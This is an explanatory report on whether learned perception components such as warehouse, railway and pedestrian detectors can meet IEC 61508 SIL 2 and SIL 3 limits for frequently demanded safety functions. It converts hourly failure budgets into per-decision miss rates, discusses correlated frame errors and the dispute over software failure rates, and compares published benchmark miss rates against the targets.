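# Can AI components meet very high integrity targets for frequently demanded safety functions?

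## Safety functions, demand rates and integrity levels

Functional safety covers equipment that must act correctly to keep people from harm, such as a valve that shuts off a gas line or a brake that stops a vehicle. International standards set numerical limits on how often such equipment may fail. Engineers wrote those limits for relays, valves and conventional software. Developers now want to use machine learning for some of the same jobs, mainly because it lets machines work in surroundings that nobody has fully mapped in advance, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Safety assessors therefore have to decide whether a component that learned its behaviour from data can meet the strictest limits for a function that must work many times a day.

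How often a safety function is needed matters a great deal. A chemical plant might need an emergency shutdown, which closes the feed to a reactor when the pressure climbs too high, about once in ten years. A driverless forklift in a busy warehouse might need its detector to stop it for a person in its path ten times an hour. If each fails one time in a thousand, the shutdown lets a dangerous event through about once in 10,000 years, while the forklift fails to stop for somebody every 100 hours, or roughly every two and a half working weeks.

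### Demands and demand modes

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, first published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in 1998. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes it as an umbrella over the separate standards for process plants, machinery, railways, cars and other sectors. A **safety function** is a function intended to achieve or maintain a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event, a definition that *Artificial Intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2024) adopts from IEC 61508. The **safe state** is a condition in which the hazard is absent, which for the forklift means standing still. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, which is one reason aviation is harder.

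A **demand** is an event that requires the function to act. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) uses the household smoke alarm to distinguish demands from activity. The sensor runs continuously, but a demand occurs only when there is smoke, which in most homes is less than once a year. Similarly, a camera on a forklift may deliver many images a second, but a demand occurs only when someone is in the way.

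A **dangerous failure** leaves the function unable to prevent the harm, as when the detector misses a person. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a person and stops the forklift, the warehouse loses a few seconds and nobody gets hurt. Such false alarms cost money, and too many will tempt operators to switch the detector off, but they do not count against the limits discussed here.

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into three modes by how often demands occur. In **low-demand mode** they occur no more than once a year, and in **high-demand mode** more often than that. In **continuous mode** the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal running, so there are no separate demands. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives burner control in furnaces and fly-by-wire flight controls as examples of continuous mode. The reactor shutdown is a low-demand function. The forklift's detector,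 at ten demands an hour, faces about 88,000 demands a year if the forklift runs all year, far above the low-demand limit of one.

### The four integrity levels

The standard grades safety functions by **safety integrity level** (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Engineers choose the level by analysing the risk and any other protection in place. The level applies to the whole function, from sensor through logic to brake or valve, so each part can account for only a share of the failures the level allows.

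For low-demand functions the limit applies to the **PFD**, the average probability that the function fails dangerously when demanded. For high-demand and continuous functions it applies to the **PFH**, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. (The letter P suggests a probability, but PFH is a frequency.) The bands are these:

| SIL | PFD (low demand) | Upper limit in words | PFH (high demand and continuous) | Upper limit in words |
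|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 demands | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100 million hours |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 1 in 1,000 demands | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 1 in 100 demands | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1 million hours |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 1 in 10 demands | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100,000 hours |

No one may claim a failure probability or rate below the SIL 4 band. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) describes the band's lower limits, 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, as the best that a single, relatively complex safety system can achieve at present. Some industries consider even SIL 4 unrealistic and exclude it, Lundteigen notes, while railway signalling relies on it because a railway has few other systems that could help reduce the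 risk.

At SIL 3, the reactor shutdown may fail up to once in 1,000 demands, while the forklift's detector may fail up to once in 10 million hours, during which it meets 100 million demands. If each failure is a miss on a single demand, the detector may miss about one person in 100 million. This is the simplest way to convert an hourly limit into a limit per decision, and it already makes the detector's target 100,000 times stricter than the shutdown's at the same SIL.

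Measured by accidents, the table's requirements are if anything less strict for the forklift's detector than for the shutdown, although they look stricter. A shutdown that only just meets SIL 3 lets through one dangerous event in 10,000 years, while a detector that only just meets it lets one through in about 1,100 years of continuous running. The two columns agree at one demand a year, because 1,000 demands then take 1,000 years, or about 9 million hours, which is close to the 10 million in the PFH column.

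Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, work through a case between these extremes. A valve has to open when the pressure in a flare drum (a vessel that collects waste gas before burning) gets too high, and a mechanical device serves as backup. They fix the tolerable accident frequency at one in 10,000 years and raise the demand rate. At two demands a year, the valve may fail once in 200 demands. At 20 a year, it may fail only once in 2,000, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The required PFH stays the same at any demand rate, because it follows directly from the tolerable accident frequency.

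Railway engineers first set a **tolerable hazard rate** (THR), the highest acceptable hourly rate of a given hazard, and then work back to the functions that control the hazard. If only one function prevents the hazard from causing harm, that function's PFH must not exceed the THR.

Manufacturers cannot always choose which measure to use. In the process industry, IEC 61511 permits either PFD or PFH for high-demand functions, though Lundteigen and colleagues complain that it gives no guidance on choosing between them. The rules for machinery are stricter. According to Intertek, the machinery safety standard ISO 13849 is among those that can require high-demand or continuous mode, and suppliers then cannot use the low-demand column.

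### Random and systematic failures

These numbers are based on the assumption that things fail for physical reasons, such as corroded contacts, fatigued springs or overheated chips. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but records from many valves give a fairly steady average failure rate. Engineers call such failures **random hardware failures** and can use their average rate in calculations.

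The flare valve shows how. Lundteigen and colleagues assume one hidden dangerous failure per million hours for the pressure sensor, a tenth of that for the logic unit and three per million hours for the valve. (The figures are hypothetical, though close to those in industry handbooks.) Together that makes 4.1 per million hours, which reliability engineers write as λ. Technicians carry out a proof test, a deliberate check for hidden faults, every τ hours. A fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden for half that interval on average, so for a function without duplicate parts

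PFD ≈ λτ / 2.

To reach one failure in 200 demands, the technicians must test every 2,439 hours, a little over three months. At 20 demands a year, they must test about every ten days. If the tolerable accident frequency is also ten times lower, they must test daily. Lundteigen and colleagues call this unrealistic, partly because so much testing would wear out the equipment. On the original figures, ten demands an hour would require 18 tests an hour.

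At high demand rates the calculation takes another form. Once the valve has stuck, the next demand will probably arrive before the next test. The rate of dangerous events is then roughly the rate at which the hardware breaks, and for a single channel

PFH ≈ λ.

The number of demands no longer appears in the calculation. This is correct for a fault that persists, such as a stuck valve or a dead sensor, but wrong for a detector that misses one person and correctly reports the next. Each demand is then a new chance to fail, so the hourly failure rate is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of a miss. Both kinds of failure count towards the same PFH limit, but only the rate of these misses rises as the warehouse gets busier.

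**Systematic failures** come from the design. Under IEC 61508, they follow deterministically from a cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove. Software bugs are the standard example. According to the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a glossary entry from the drilling industry, the bug is present from the start. It causes a failure when some input activates it.

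Suppose a programmer gives a timer too few digits, so that it rolls over after 50 days of running and the brake command is lost. Every copy of the machine has this fault. A spare channel that runs the same program and starts at the same time fails at the same moment, so this is also a **common-cause failure**. The machine never fails this way if operators switch it off every evening, but it fails once every 50 days if it runs round the clock. The failure rate therefore depends on how people use the machine as much as on the machine itself. Engineers will correct the bug once they know about it, so the rate that matters is that of failures from bugs nobody has found yet.

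For this reason, IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It instead lets a manufacturer claim that a safety function achieves its target if the manufacturer has met all the requirements in the standard. Those requirements are largely about how to develop the product, and they become more demanding as the level rises. According to the lists that Lundteigen reproduces, programmers should avoid features that are hard to verify, such as recursion and pointers, at every level. Automated checking of error-prone code is optional at SIL 1 and 2 but "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4, where anyone who leaves it out has to explain why. On one safety controller from the engineering company ABB, programmers who write structured text for safety functions may not use loops.

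A team that follows the SIL 3 list has shown that it worked carefully, but it has not measured a failure rate. The step from careful work to "less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours" is a convention, which the IEC itself bases on experience and judgement. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), repeats it almost word for word. Conventional development supports this convention by leaving something to check at each stage: a written requirement ("trip the reactor on high pressure"), a design that implements it, and code that a reviewer can trace back to the requirement. In the 1980s many engineers doubted that software belonged in safety systems because its faults could stay hidden for years, and this traceable record was a large part of the answer to them.

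### What a learned component is

A **learned component** is a system part whose behaviour developers set by training it on data. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as "person, four metres ahead". The multiplications use stored numbers called parameters or weights, and a large network has millions or billions of them.

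Developers set a person detector's weights by training it on images in which they have labelled the people. A training algorithm runs the images through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows with each missed person, wrong label or misplaced outline. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this process many times. For a safety function, the developers would normally freeze the weights after training and install the network. The component then no longer learns, and the same image should produce the same output every time.

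Developers test a person detector on labelled images that they kept out of its training. The share it gets wrong is the **test error**. If it misses 50 of 10,000 people, its miss rate is 0.5 per cent.

Such a component can fail even if its program contains no mistake. The code that multiplies and adds is ordinary software, and ISO/IEC accepts that engineers can review it as such. Such failures come from the weights. The National Academies report that training rarely brings the loss down to zero even on the training images, and zero loss there would guarantee nothing about new images after deployment. Mathematical bounds on the loss exist, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. So a network may overlook a person crouching behind a pallet while its code runs exactly as the programmer intended. The developers have no faulty line to correct. They can add images of crouching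 people and train again, but the new weights may then change the output on other images too.

The usual checks are also harder to apply to AI components. Lundteigen, who reads the current edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI, points out that the specification of a trained system is only implicit in its training data. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a person looks like, the way an engineer can write down the pressure at which a valve must open. The data therefore have to serve as the specification, and if they leave out important cases, the model gets those cases wrong. Such gaps are hard to identify. Images contain so many pixels that any two images are far apart when compared pixel by pixel, which makes it difficult to define when a set of images covers a warehouse. According to the National Academies, nobody can find the gaps by inspecting the inside of a large network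 either.

By the definitions above, these errors are systematic failures. If the frozen network is shown the same image of the crouching person, it will miss that person again. In use, images hardly ever repeat exactly, and the misses look randomly scattered among the successes. Developers therefore quote error rates for neural networks, whereas makers of conventional safety software hardly ever quote them for bugs. The network's 0.5 per cent miss rate has the same weakness as the timer bug's rate. It was measured on one set of 10,000 people, and the same network can have a different miss rate in a warehouse with dimmer lights or different work clothes.

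## Converting an hourly target into a required accuracy per decision

A miss rate of 0.5 per cent is measured per person, while a limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours is measured per hour, so comparing them requires knowing how many people the detector encounters in an hour. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a review from the train manufacturer Alstom, skips this step. It gives the railway table of tolerable hazard rates, notes that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, and concludes that this falls short. That is right for a function with frequent demands, but it does not follow from the hazard rates and accuracy range alone. A component that is wrong once in 100 decisions fails every 100 hours on average if it decides once an hour. If it decides once a year, it fails every 100 years on average, which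 is good enough for SIL 1.

Accuracy also counts misses and false alarms together. If one image in 100 shows a person, a program that always reports that nobody is there is 99 per cent accurate but misses every person. The relevant figure is therefore the miss rate, the share of demands to which the component fails to respond.

### From an hourly budget to a miss rate

The calculation itself is short. An engineer decides how much of the PFH limit the learned component may use up, estimates how many demands arrive in an hour, and divides:

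tolerable miss rate per demand = component's hourly budget ÷ demands per hour.

The AI component can use only part of the limit, because cameras, wiring and brakes fail too. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends reserving a provisional budget for each hazard as a fraction of the overall risk criterion. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband and Schäbe, of Siemens Mobility and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, consider a low-demand function at SIL 1, which may fail once in ten demands. They allot half of that limit to the hardware and half to the algorithm. They then split the algorithm's 0.05 into 0.025 for wrong classifications and 0.025 for the chance that its error rate, estimated from a finite sample, is off. The algorithm's estimated error rate may therefore be at most a quarter of the nominal limit.

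The table below gives the learned component half of the upper PFH limit and makes no further deduction.

| Demands | SIL 2: tolerable miss rate | In words | SIL 3: tolerable miss rate | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 83,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 830,000 |
| One an hour | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 2 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 20 million |
| Ten an hour | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 20 million | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 200 million |
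| 100 an hour | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 200 million | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 2 billion |

With ten demands an hour and a miss rate of 0.5 per cent, the forklift's detector would miss somebody every 20 hours on average, which is a million times too often for SIL 3. Even at SIL 2 with one demand a day, its miss rate would be about 400 times too high.

The standard's PFH column does not give the required accuracy per decision. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) acknowledges that an hourly frequency does not directly reflect the reliability of a function that acts on demand. It still recommends PFH for high-demand functions, arguing that PFD can lead to over-engineering.

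Because the calculation divides by the demand rate, a mistake in that rate matters as much as a mistake in the budget. Warehouse operators can count the people who cross a forklift's path, but on a public road engineers have to estimate how much of the time an error would matter. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) makes this estimate for highway driving (MTBF means mean time between failures). It divides driving into three speed ranges and multiplies the probability of being in each range by the probability of a potentially dangerous traffic situation there. The three products add up to about 0.2, so roughly one severe perception error in five can become a vehicle failure. The perception system may then make five such errors for every vehicle failure that the target allows. This assumes that misses are equally likely at all speeds, which the paper notes may not hold entirely, because a faster car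 has to see further ahead.

### What counts as one decision

Treating each camera frame as a separate decision makes the target look unattainable. A camera at 30 frames a second delivers 108,000 frames an hour, and the network produces an output for each. Dividing the whole SIL 3 limit by 108,000 gives about 10⁻¹², or one error in a trillion frames.

However, the frame is the wrong unit, because most frames show nobody for the detector to miss. If each of the ten people an hour stays in view for three seconds, only 900 of the 108,000 frames contain a person. Missing one of those frames is usually harmless, because the next arrives a thirtieth of a second later. If the detector misses somebody in all 90 frames, the result is still only one collision. Even if frames always failed together like this, a miss rate of 10⁻⁸ in the frames that show a person would meet the SIL 3 limit. The per-frame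 figure of 10⁻¹² is about 10,000 times stricter.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, insists that anyone applying statistics to software must first define a trial, with a starting state, a triggering input and an outcome that is either success or failure. For the forklift, a trial begins when a person in its path becomes detectable and ends at the last moment when braking would still prevent contact. The trial succeeds if the stop command comes between these two moments. Each trial is one demand, the unit used in the table above.

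The rest of the system determines how many frames fit into one demand and how many of them the network may get wrong. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches another that has stopped ahead. A tracker, a program that remembers earlier detections, loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash, so a crash takes 14 misses in a row. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a network that overlooked the car in 30 per cent of frames would miss it 14 times in a row with a probability of 0.3¹⁴, about 5 × 10⁻⁸. This would meet a target of one in 10 million, but such a good result from a very bad detector is a reason to doubt the calculation.

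According to *The missing link* (2021), a safety argument needs a formula that links errors on single frames to the hazard, because the component handles one frame at a time but the hazard depends on a sequence of errors. The formula may have to change with the conditions. Errors other than missed detections also matter. If a network repeatedly puts an oncoming car in slightly the wrong place, the automated vehicle can misjudge the car's speed and make a dangerous left turn.

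### A worked example from aviation

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the full conversion for an aircraft emergency braking system. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network looks for No Entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera. If it finds one, the system warns the pilots that they are approaching a restricted area. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

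Other faults use up part of this allowance, which leaves 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. Pai halves that figure because an aircraft encounters two such signs on an average flight. The result, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, in effect allows the system to miss one sign in 5,000. This target is lenient. For an average flight of four hours, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight is one failure in 10,000 hours, ten times the maximum rate that SIL 1 permits.

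The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, and the network has to recognise a sign from as far as 85 metres. The aircraft covers 46 metres in the three seconds a pilot needs to react, and braking takes another 20. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for recognising the sign. The network processes 12 images in this time. The system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, in any order, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

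Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of seven or more is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are the missed ones. For exactly seven misses it is 792. (Pai prints the last exponent as n − 1, a slip for n − i.)

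At p = 0.124, the probability of exactly seven misses is 1.84 × 10⁻⁴ and that of exactly eight is 0.16 × 10⁻⁴. Nine or more misses add very little, so the total equals the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The network can therefore miss the sign in about one image in eight and still meet the limit. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to allow for worse performance on new images than in testing. Checking this margin takes more than 26,000 independent test images. At 0.1 the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, so if the network misses the sign in one image in ten, the system misses one sign in 20,000.

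The result depends heavily on the voting rule. If the system needed seven detections out of 12, the tolerable miss rate would drop to about 0.08, and if it needed only five, the rate would rise to about 0.17. Requiring fewer detections makes false alarms more likely, but Pai's analysis does not yet cover those because it includes only taxi runs where a sign is present.

The formula also applies to stricter targets. If the system may miss only one sign in 10 million, the network would need a miss rate of about 0.04 per image under the same rule. This target is 2,000 times stricter, but the network has to improve by a factor of only three. If this held in practice, fairly ordinary networks could meet very high integrity targets.

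### When successive images fail together

It does not hold, because the formula treats errors on the 12 images as independent. One camera takes all 12 within 1.2 seconds, and they show the same sign from almost the same angle in the same light. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that whether a detector succeeds depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. Its example is a distant black car, which absorbs the pulses of a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) in one frame after another.

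Suppose one No Entry sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every image. The probability of failure then cannot fall below 10⁻³, however well the network recognises the other 999. That is five times Pai's limit and 10,000 times a limit of 10⁻⁷. Yet the faded signs barely change the average miss rate per image. If the network misses ordinary signs in 9 per cent of images, the faded ones raise the average to 9.1 per cent, which still meets the requirement of 10 per cent.

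In the extreme case, all 12 images of every sign succeed or fail together. Twelve images are then worth no more than one, and the miss rate per image has to be 2 × 10⁻⁴, some 600 times stricter than 0.124. Real detectors lie somewhere between the extremes, and only measurements on whole sequences can establish where. (Two separate detectors that watch the same scene raise a similar difficulty.)

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent but argues that the binomial model serves only to set the requirements, and that developers must then verify the network on realistic sequences of correlated images. Pai also argues that any network that meets the requirements will meet the safety target, because random errors lie between the best case, where the network is always right, and the worst, where it is always wrong.

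The second argument fails because a network can satisfy the limit per image and still break the limit per sign, as the faded signs show. The first argument is sound. Pai's list of requirements includes the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, and verification has to cover that limit too. But this makes the figure of 0.1 a training target for developers, while the safety claim has to rest on counting missed signs. For a target of 10⁻⁷, that means showing that the network persistently misses fewer than one sign in 10 million.

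Two detectors with the same miss rate can differ greatly in safety, depending on whether their misses are isolated or correlated in long sequences. A mediocre miss rate can therefore look worse than it is. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations in which an autonomous vehicle follows another. The share of simulations without a collision rose with the share of frames in which the system detected the vehicle ahead, but only up to about 75 per cent, after which it levelled off. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap in detection was short.

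### The dispute over failure rates

The conversion assumes that a network has a failure rate, but many safety engineers deny that software can have one, because its failures are systematic.

DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, takes this view, stating that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Daniels and Tudor (2022) defend this position in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, arguing that a program's reliability is either 1 or 0. They object mainly to the assumption that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. A 16-bit counter, for example, works 65,535 times and fails the next time. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020.

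Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extends the objection to machine learning. Khlaaf considers that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and distracts from the real task of finding the design faults that cause systematic failures. In Khlaaf's view, the problem is worse for learned models because of their scale and complexity.

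The usual reply is that the randomness lies in the inputs. Pai writes the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) × Pr(x), summed over all possible inputs x.

Here 1(x) equals 1 if the network gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. The values of 1(x) are fixed once training ends. Pr(x) depends on conditions at the airport or the warehouse, where nobody knows in advance when a difficult image will turn up.

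Braband and Schäbe reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They argue that machine learning is a form of statistical fitting, like drawing a line through a cloud of points, and that statistical procedures make errors at some rate. Functional safety standards require predictable behaviour, and Braband and Schäbe would accept statistically predictable behaviour from an AI system. Its errors then count against the budget for random dangerous failures. This makes clear how to account for the errors, but not how to determine their rate. Their worked example sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement, and they call it academic because they assume the measurement follows a normal distribution. They pose the safety argument for a set of points from an unknown source as an open research challenge.

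Ladkin answers Daniels and Tudor's two examples separately. The counter carries a value over from one run to the next, so the runs are not independent trials. Resetting the memory before each run removes the objection. A frozen image network is less prone to this problem than much conventional software because it usually keeps nothing from one image to the next, although a tracker behind it does. In the leap-year example, Ladkin denies that anyone could have been confident in the program, because four years without a 29 February had never tested it on that date.

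This is a fair answer, but it makes any failure rate depend on the mix of inputs. Programmers can predict 29 February from the calendar, but nobody has a comparable list of the rare sights that might cause a person detector in a warehouse to fail.

Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, also defend the use of failure probabilities for software. They say the simplest model requires successive demands to be independent and the probability of failure to stay constant. They find both conditions plausible for a nuclear reactor's protection system, where a year may pass between demands. The software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B reactor in England was allowed no more than one failure in 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that it met this requirement.

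The assumption that demands are independent is much less realistic for a forklift that meets ten people an hour. The ten encounters share the same lighting, the same dust on the lens and probably the same work jackets, and some involve the same person. Dividing the hourly target by the demand rate is still valid, because the average number of failures per hour equals the demand rate times the average miss rate, however the failures cluster. But the average miss rate is harder to estimate, because a thousand demands from one night shift provide much less evidence about the detector than a thousand from different shifts and sites.

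Schäbe returned to the subject in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (2025), this time for hardware alone. Since the environment triggers systematic failures at random times, a probabilistic model may still be valid, but according to Schäbe, nobody has ever described these failures with one because nobody knows how. Some new conditions, such as a heavier load, only change the probability of failure, while others make it meaningless. For example, a device without high-voltage protection fails as soon as it is exposed to high voltage, whatever the laboratory statistics were. For a person detector, dimmer lamps would only change the probability, but someone deliberately trying to fool the detector would make the probability meaningless.

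Aviation regulators have not settled the matter either. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Pai (2023) reported that the joint American and European committee writing guidance on machine learning had split along the same lines as in the old argument over whether software has failure rates. In its draft guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency accepted failure rates for machine-learned models, which Pai thought contradicted its position that software has none.

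There is good reason to treat the two differently, though, because programmers leave out bugs they do not know about, whereas a network's developers install it knowing that it misses some share of people. Giving the network no failure rate would count a known source of dangerous failures as zero in the budget. Khlaaf's objection still applies to what such a rate can achieve, since an average of 9.1 per cent does not help anyone find the faded signs.

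## Error rates that learned components have reached

If a person detector faces ten demands an hour and is allowed half the PFH limit, it must miss at most one person in 20 million at SIL 2 and one in 200 million at SIL 3. Detectors with published results miss between one person in 12 and one in three, and they can miss most people in images chosen for their difficulty. These published results come from laboratory tests and **benchmarks**, which are collections of labelled images that researchers use to compare networks, rather than from products in service.

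### Measured miss rates

The test closest to the forklift's task took place at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues) describes a robot arm that must stop when a person comes near. Three ceiling cameras film the arm, and publicly available networks detect people in the images. The 2,520 test frames contained 7,532 labelled people, of whom the networks missed 1,897, or 25 per cent. The team had deliberately collected difficult cases, so the networks would probably miss a smaller share of people during an ordinary shift.

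Kurzidem and colleagues aimed for fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is also the upper limit of SIL 1. To meet this target, they suggest combining nine consecutive frames, so that the system fails only if the network overlooks the person in all nine. The probability of that is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. But this is a probability per person, while the limit is per hour. At ten demands an hour, the system would fail about 4 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, and it would need 11 frames to meet the limit.

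The calculation also requires the misses to be independent, as Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge. That is implausible because the conditions they list as weaknesses all last much longer than nine frames: people tying a shoe, people hidden behind a box they are carrying, and people in unusual clothing such as fire protection suits.

In *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first benchmark suite for railway perception. A network has to draw a box around every person, vehicle, signal and so on in 500 test images. These images contain roughly 1,750 people if they resemble the rest of the collection. A detection counts if the overlap between the drawn box and the labelled box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. The best network scored 71.2 out of 100 for people, 45.5 for road vehicles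 and 15.3 for bicycles.

These scores are average precision, not miss rates. Average precision starts with the detections the network is most confident about, gradually adds less confident ones, and averages the share that are correct over the share of people found. It cannot exceed the largest share of people the network finds at any setting. The best network can therefore find at least 71 per cent of people, and miss at most 29 per cent, if the railway accepts every false alarm. It would miss more people at a setting with few enough false alarms for trains to run.

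*Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better figure for a narrower railway task. A freight wagon rolled over 60 objects, including bones, roof tiles and steel wedges, at 5 to 15 km/h, and a network that reads vibration sensors had to distinguish these events from 96 ordinary ones, such as crossing a switch. The network's mean accuracy was 99.6 per cent, compared with 85 and 89 per cent for two conventional methods with fixed thresholds. With only 156 events, however, one misclassified event gives a sensor an error rate of 0.6 per cent. The function can stop the train and raise the alarm only after the train has hit an object.

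CityPersons, which has 500 street images in its validation set, is a common test of detecting pedestrians from cars. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists results on this test, the best of which is from a 2022 network that missed 8.7 per cent of pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 per cent visible. When less of the person was visible, it missed 32.6 per cent. Both figures are averages over nine settings, ranging from one false alarm per 100 images to one per image.

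*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) shows how much error rates depend on the choice of images. It tested a frozen pedestrian detector on frames from the driving dataset ZOD, selected because they contained hidden, small or crowded pedestrians. The detector missed 87.3 per cent of these pedestrians. The test was meant as a stress test, so this rate is not comparable with the best results elsewhere.

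### Distance from SIL 2 and SIL 3

The table below compares these results with the targets for ten demands an hour. Gaps are in powers of ten, so a gap of 6 means the error rate is a million times the target.

| Task | Test | Error rate | Gap to SIL 2 | Gap to SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People near a robot arm (Kurzidem and colleagues) | 7,532 labelled people, difficult cases | 25.2% missed | 6.7 | 7.7 |
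| People near railway tracks (Bätz and colleagues) | 500 images | at most 28.8% missed, with unlimited false alarms | at most 6.8 | at most 7.8 |
| Objects under a train's wheels (Herrmann and colleagues) | 156 events | 0.4% wrong, including false alarms | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Mostly visible pedestrians (Feifel and colleagues) | 500 images | 8.7% missed | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Heavily hidden pedestrians (Feifel and colleagues) | same images | 32.6% missed | 6.8 | 7.8 |
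| Pedestrians in frames selected for risk (*Do Not Forget the Obvious*) | selected ZOD frames | 87.3% missed | 7.2 | 8.2 |

At one demand a day, every gap shrinks by 2.4 powers of ten. This matters most for the vibration sensors, since trains rarely run over things. For detecting people, a large gap remains even at that rate, and better networks have closed little of it so far. On CityPersons, the miss rate for mostly visible pedestrians fell from 11.0 per cent for a 2019 network to 8.7 per cent for the 2022 network, an improvement of a tenth of a power of ten. Newer networks may well do better, but they would have to improve far faster than that to close the gap.

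The table treats each image as one demand, which overstates the gap if misses on successive images are partly independent. But misses can also be very persistent. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, describe a recording in which a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or 160 frames. If misses were independent, even a detector that missed the vehicle in 90 per cent of frames would miss it 160 times in a row only about once in 20 million attempts.

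Lefebvre Renard and colleagues state that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy. They give no source, but the range fits many of the headline figures for railways. *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) lists earlier systems with 98.6 per cent accuracy at finding tracks, 89.5 per cent precision on small objects and 99.5 per cent accuracy at detecting elephants. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so a system can have 100 per cent precision and still miss most objects.

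The range is too favourable for detecting people. The detectors missed 9 per cent of mostly visible pedestrians, 25 per cent of people in the difficult robot images and 33 per cent of heavily hidden pedestrians. Even a miss rate of 1 per cent would fall short of SIL 2 by 5.3 powers of ten. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railways do not currently use AI where lives depend on it, for example to detect an obstacle on the rails.

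### Harmless and dangerous misses

Benchmarks count all misses equally, although many could never hurt anyone. Kaul and colleagues contrast a parked car missed 50 metres away in the next lane with a car missed 10 metres straight ahead. For each missed object, they calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake or swerve to avoid it. For each object detected that isn't there, they calculate how much speed the vehicle would lose by braking for it. On two public driving datasets, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error.

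Counting only dangerous misses helps less than it seems to. If 93 per cent of a detector's misses are harmless, its dangerous miss rate is 14 times lower than its overall miss rate, which narrows the gap by 1.2 powers of ten. If 65 per cent are harmless, the gap narrows by half a power of ten. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors that deserve attention, but say these measures cannot replace tests in which the vehicle reacts to what it detects.

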